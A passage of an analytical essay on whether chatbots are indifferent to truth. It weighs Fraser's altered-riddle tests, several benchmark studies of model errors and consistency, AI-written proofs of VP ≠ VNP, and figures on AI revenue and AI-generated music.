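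OpenAI can make these losses overall and still make money on the answers it sells. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. That left about $2.2 billion, and the operating loss of $9.3 billion came from other spending, such as developing its next models. How reassuring this is depends on which costs OpenAI counts as direct.

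Selling chatbots does not have to lose this much money, either. Dina reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, although the two companies count revenue differently.

So "expensive" was a fair description of the business, and still is for OpenAI, but a single answer has always cost little compared with half an hour of a person's time. If answers had been expensive, Stack Overflow would have had far fewer of them to deal with.

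### What happens to the output

The music streaming service Deezer publishes unusually good figures on scale. They show what can happen when production becomes automatic, though they don't measure bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because a song is neither true nor false. In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, non-fraudulent streams of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

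The share is low partly because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so few people come across them by accident. It might be higher on a service without this policy. The low share therefore doesn't show that listeners reject the music when they hear it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell which of three songs a human had made.

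Unlike Stack Overflow, Deezer uses a program to do the checking. By August 2026 the program had identified more than 42 million AI tracks, which no team of volunteers could have done. But it only has to detect whether AI made a track. A similar program for text would not show whether an answer was correct, so a site that used it to remove AI answers would lose the good ones along with the bad. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the volume of AI music as a serious problem and its tool as a solution.

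### Is cheap, imperfect text worth having?

People may want cheap text even if it contains errors, and many uses don't depend on the output being true. White asks ChatGPT for words she can't quite remember, and she recognises the right one when she sees it. People who write in a second language use chatbots to polish their emails. White compares chatbots to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. She warns other critics that readers who have found chatbots useful will stop listening to anyone who calls the tools worthless.

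She is less impressed by many of the tasks for which mediocre text is good enough. She suggests that an email may be unnecessary if one person has a chatbot write it and the recipient has a chatbot summarise it, and that an automatic report may have no readers if nobody objects to it. This seems right about some office work, but it would not have helped Doctorow, who needed to send his letter whether or not anyone enjoyed reading it.

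White concludes that the benefits are real but look small beside the costs, which she says include electricity and water, badly paid work on training data, lost jobs and fakes. In the spring of 2024, she also wrote that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a technology that is only "kind of useful". OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Either she was wrong about what such an industry needs, or the technology has become more useful since she tried it.

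Revenue shows that customers think the product is worth its price to them, but that isn't enough to tell whether the benefits justify the expense and the harm to other people. The price doesn't include the time of a volunteer who has to check an answer that someone else generated, or the loss to a student whose reference letter no longer counts for much.

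## How has the argument fared as models improved?

Fraser kept testing chatbots after publishing his essay, and by 2025, when he talked to Ben Riley, newer models had begun to pass one of his earliest tests. The true answer to most questions is also the one people write most often, so a program that only imitates text can look as good as one that works out the answer. His altered riddles are a fair test of his thesis because the familiar answer to them is wrong, which makes it possible to distinguish between the two kinds of program.

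### Fraser's own tests

One of Fraser's first altered riddles was a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. The contestant should accept, because the first pick is right only one time in three. In Fraser's version the doors are transparent, so the contestant picks the door with the car and would lose by switching. GPT-3 almost always recommended switching. When Fraser objected that the doors were transparent, it responded that this was a common misconception.

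By 2025 the newer models rarely got this wrong. Fraser was "quite sure" that OpenAI had trained them on his examples, and one reason to take the suspicion seriously is that an altered version of another old riddle still led them to the wrong answer. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle so that the surgeon is the boy's father, "his mother" is wrong, but it is still the answer that usually follows such a story.

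Fraser also tried a clerical task. He asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, for the latest game, starting lineup and top rebounder of each of the 30 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams. It was right for about nine of them. The report also described one player as on loan from another team, though NBA teams don't loan players. Fraser called the report useless, and for his purpose it was. But each team's entry contained about seven facts (the game, five starters and the rebounder). A tool that got 84% of such facts right, with errors scattered at random, would have a fully correct entry for only 30% of teams.

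Fraser conceded that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were better at some tasks. But he had seen DeepSeek's model defend a wrong answer with made-up mathematical rules, and he suspected "cargo cult stuff", meaning text that resembles thinking without the process that produces thought in people. He was persuaded because the models treated an easy problem just like a hard one.

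*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, and varied how much reasoning some of them did. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was reliably right on 55% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions with little reasoning, and on 97.5% with a lot. On questions about pictures, it improved only from 67% to 70%. So written steps help models answer correctly when a task has steps to write down, whether or not anything like human thought lies behind them.

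Fraser's complaint about easy problems holds for some models but not others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only about 200 reasoning tokens per question. Gemini 4 Neon used almost 10,000 at its highest setting, but did just as well at a low setting with about 800.

### Was it adding?

Fraser said that a model that fails a 40-digit sum "wasn't adding", since even a child can add such numbers given enough time.

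However, we should expect any slightly unreliable adder to fail more often on longer sums. Someone who adds column by column and gets each column right 99% of the time will get a 10-digit sum right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 40-digit sum right about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). This person is certainly adding, but still gets about a third of the 40-digit sums wrong.

People make slips of this kind on very easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues gave their questions to people who worked at their own pace, with at most pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. When asked to give the capital letters in a sentence, three people out of four left one out or added one. These mistakes don't show that they weren't reading the sentence.

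Some of the models' mistakes look similar. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small, cheap models. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Anyone who saw only the final answer would have wrongly concluded that the model had not carried out the procedure. But these cases also give Fraser's side some support, because if a model's answer can differ from its own correct working, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the working produced it.

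The positions of the wrong digits would help show whether a model was adding carelessly or guessing. Forgetting a carry usually makes one digit wrong. A model that guessed the total would more often get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong, because the first digits depend on the rough size of the numbers and the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Fraser reported only how long the numbers were when the models started to fail, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

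### Altered puzzles

In 2023, a Scientific American reporter tried something like Fraser's method on ChatGPT. *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* describes a puzzle in which two missiles start 1,317 miles apart and fly towards each other at 9,000 and 21,000 miles per hour, and the solver must say how far apart they are one minute before they collide. Together they cover 500 miles a minute, so the answer is 500 miles and the starting distance is irrelevant. ChatGPT worked out the 500 and then subtracted it from 1,317. It found the right answer after the reporter told it that the starting distance was a red herring, but made the same mistake again when she changed the missiles to boats and used different numbers.

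The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) then gathered dozens of such puzzles in *Misguided Attention*. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and the reader can divert it towards one who is alive. In another, somebody puts a dead cat into Schrödinger's box, and the reader must say how likely it is to be alive a day later. Many models answered the famous version instead. cpldcpu compares this to the Einstellung effect, in which people apply a learned routine to a problem it doesn't fit. By January 2025, cpldcpu had noted that models had steadily improved, especially once OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

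*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which was directly inspired by Fraser's posts, tests models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved nearly all the originals. On the variations, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% right and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o got 29.5%. The reasoning model solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and missed three that GPT-4o solved, so reasoning clearly helped. But some of the low scores may be due to ambiguous puzzles. In one variation, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the only bridge or getting any fur wet. A multiple-choice version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald, and many people would hesitate over that.

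*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) had a better design because it tested people as well as models on the original and altered versions of each riddle. It included 100 people and nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

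| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People tended to miss a riddle's trick, while models tended to find tricks in riddles that had none. Fascendini and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. A model that could recite a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. This is close to what one would expect from Fraser's account, since the familiar text itself seems to lead the model to a wrong answer.

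The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, though, so these scores are a poor guide to what a user of the best products would have seen. Scores also differed widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others on the altered riddles, and got 91% of answers right across both kinds of riddle.

### Does training on a riddle cure the problem?

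Altered riddles can't easily show whether a model has learned to read carefully or has just seen the altered version too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a question that has no famous answer to recite: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers doesn't make the problem harder, so a model that understands it should do equally well on every version.

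GPT-4 got almost every attempt right with one pair of numbers and almost none with another. Across four versions of the question, GPT-4 averaged 48% correct, GPT-4o 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and most other models were well below 40%. The same models did well on control questions with the same opening, such as how many girls there are in total, where the answer is also M + 1. They could count Alice among the girls but often did not count her among her brother's sisters.

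To test the effect of targeted training, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on examples of the problem. Its score rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related problem that included both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern of scores soon after the team published the original problem. That fits Fraser's suspicion about the transparent doors but doesn't prove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a month after the problem did, which is a short time for a new puzzle to be included in a large model's training.

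Reasoning models did better, but the improvement was uneven. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on a standard set of competition math problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on three of the harder versions.

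All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam used a language model to sort the wrong answers of the 18 newer models by cause. In about 8% of those wrong answers, or roughly 0.8% of all answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The exam includes many other kinds of question, so 0.8% is not a failure rate on altered riddles, but it shows that the fault Fraser found still occurs in the newer models.

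### Proofs that nobody had written

The best evidence against the essay's thesis comes from mathematics, where models have produced true statements that were not in any text they could have imitated. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a table with n rows, both involve n! products (more than 3.6 million when n is 10). The determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

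Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(c (log n)^(4/3)),

for some positive constant c. A fixed power of n, such as nᵏ, is the same as 2^(k log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof reaches the same conclusion with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in his field so far. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* adds that the result mainly interests specialists for now, and that the more famous question of P versus NP remains open. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies them well beyond what a journal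 would normally demand.

Lean can check a model's proofs, but it can't make up for a model that has no understanding of the subject. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has ten plausible continuations, only one of which works, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. The model has to propose the right step far more often than chance would. In mathematics, then, something makes its output depend on what is true, most likely training on checkable answers. A defender of Fraser could reply that Lean guarantees the truth of the proof while the model only supplies plausible text, and that Frankfurt allows bullshit to happen to be true, but this doesn't explain how the model proposes the right steps so often.

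People can also check a model's output. Aaronson describes a new algorithm that settled a problem open for decades. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The three researchers who posted it wrote that its main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified and simplified them. The model's unchecked output was good enough to be worth their time.

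Progress on paid work has been almost as fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Work that merely looked plausible would be unlikely to satisfy a judge that often, but a client would still have to check each project, because about 59% fell short.

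### Being right every time

When Fraser posted an example of ChatGPT failing, people often replied with a screenshot of it answering the same question correctly. He thought this made matters worse. He asked how useful a program is if it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell which in advance.

Humanity's First Exam measures this directly. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times. The last column of the table, calculated from the first, shows what the result would be if every error were random and independent of the others.

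| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The five models average 86% on the 16 tries. That is higher than it would be if their errors were independent, because a model that fails a question tends to fail it again. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, got almost exactly the same questions wrong every time. This makes answers more consistent, but it also means that asking again often won't expose a mistake.

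Errors on different questions were much closer to independent, even within a group. This matters for tasks like Fraser's basketball report. If a report contains 30 facts and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Almost half of such reports would contain at least one error. With seven facts for each of 30 teams, the chance of a perfect report would be 0.98²¹⁰, or about 1.4%. To get the full table right nine times in ten, a tool would need to get each fact right 99.95% of the time.

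The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. It also isn't obvious that people would do better. On the 136 original questions, a single person was right 91% of the time, below the top models, and nobody measured whether people would be consistent over 16 tries. People did worst on logic, though, while models did worst on pictures, and misperception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. An error such as miscounting the mugs in a photograph seems more like a failure of perception than indifference to truth.

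How a model behaves when it is wrong bears more directly on whether it is bullshitting. On the questions they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. These figures would be evidence against indifference to the truth if the models hedged less when they were right, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure hedging on correct answers.

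Chatbots make far more errors on some everyday questions than on the exam. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about how and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web.

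Voting rules resemble the birthdays that base models get wrong, because no general principle predicts a registration deadline. The rules also differ by state and change between elections, so an outdated answer sounds as plausible as a current one. A voter can find the mistake only by looking up the official rules, which would have answered the question without the model.
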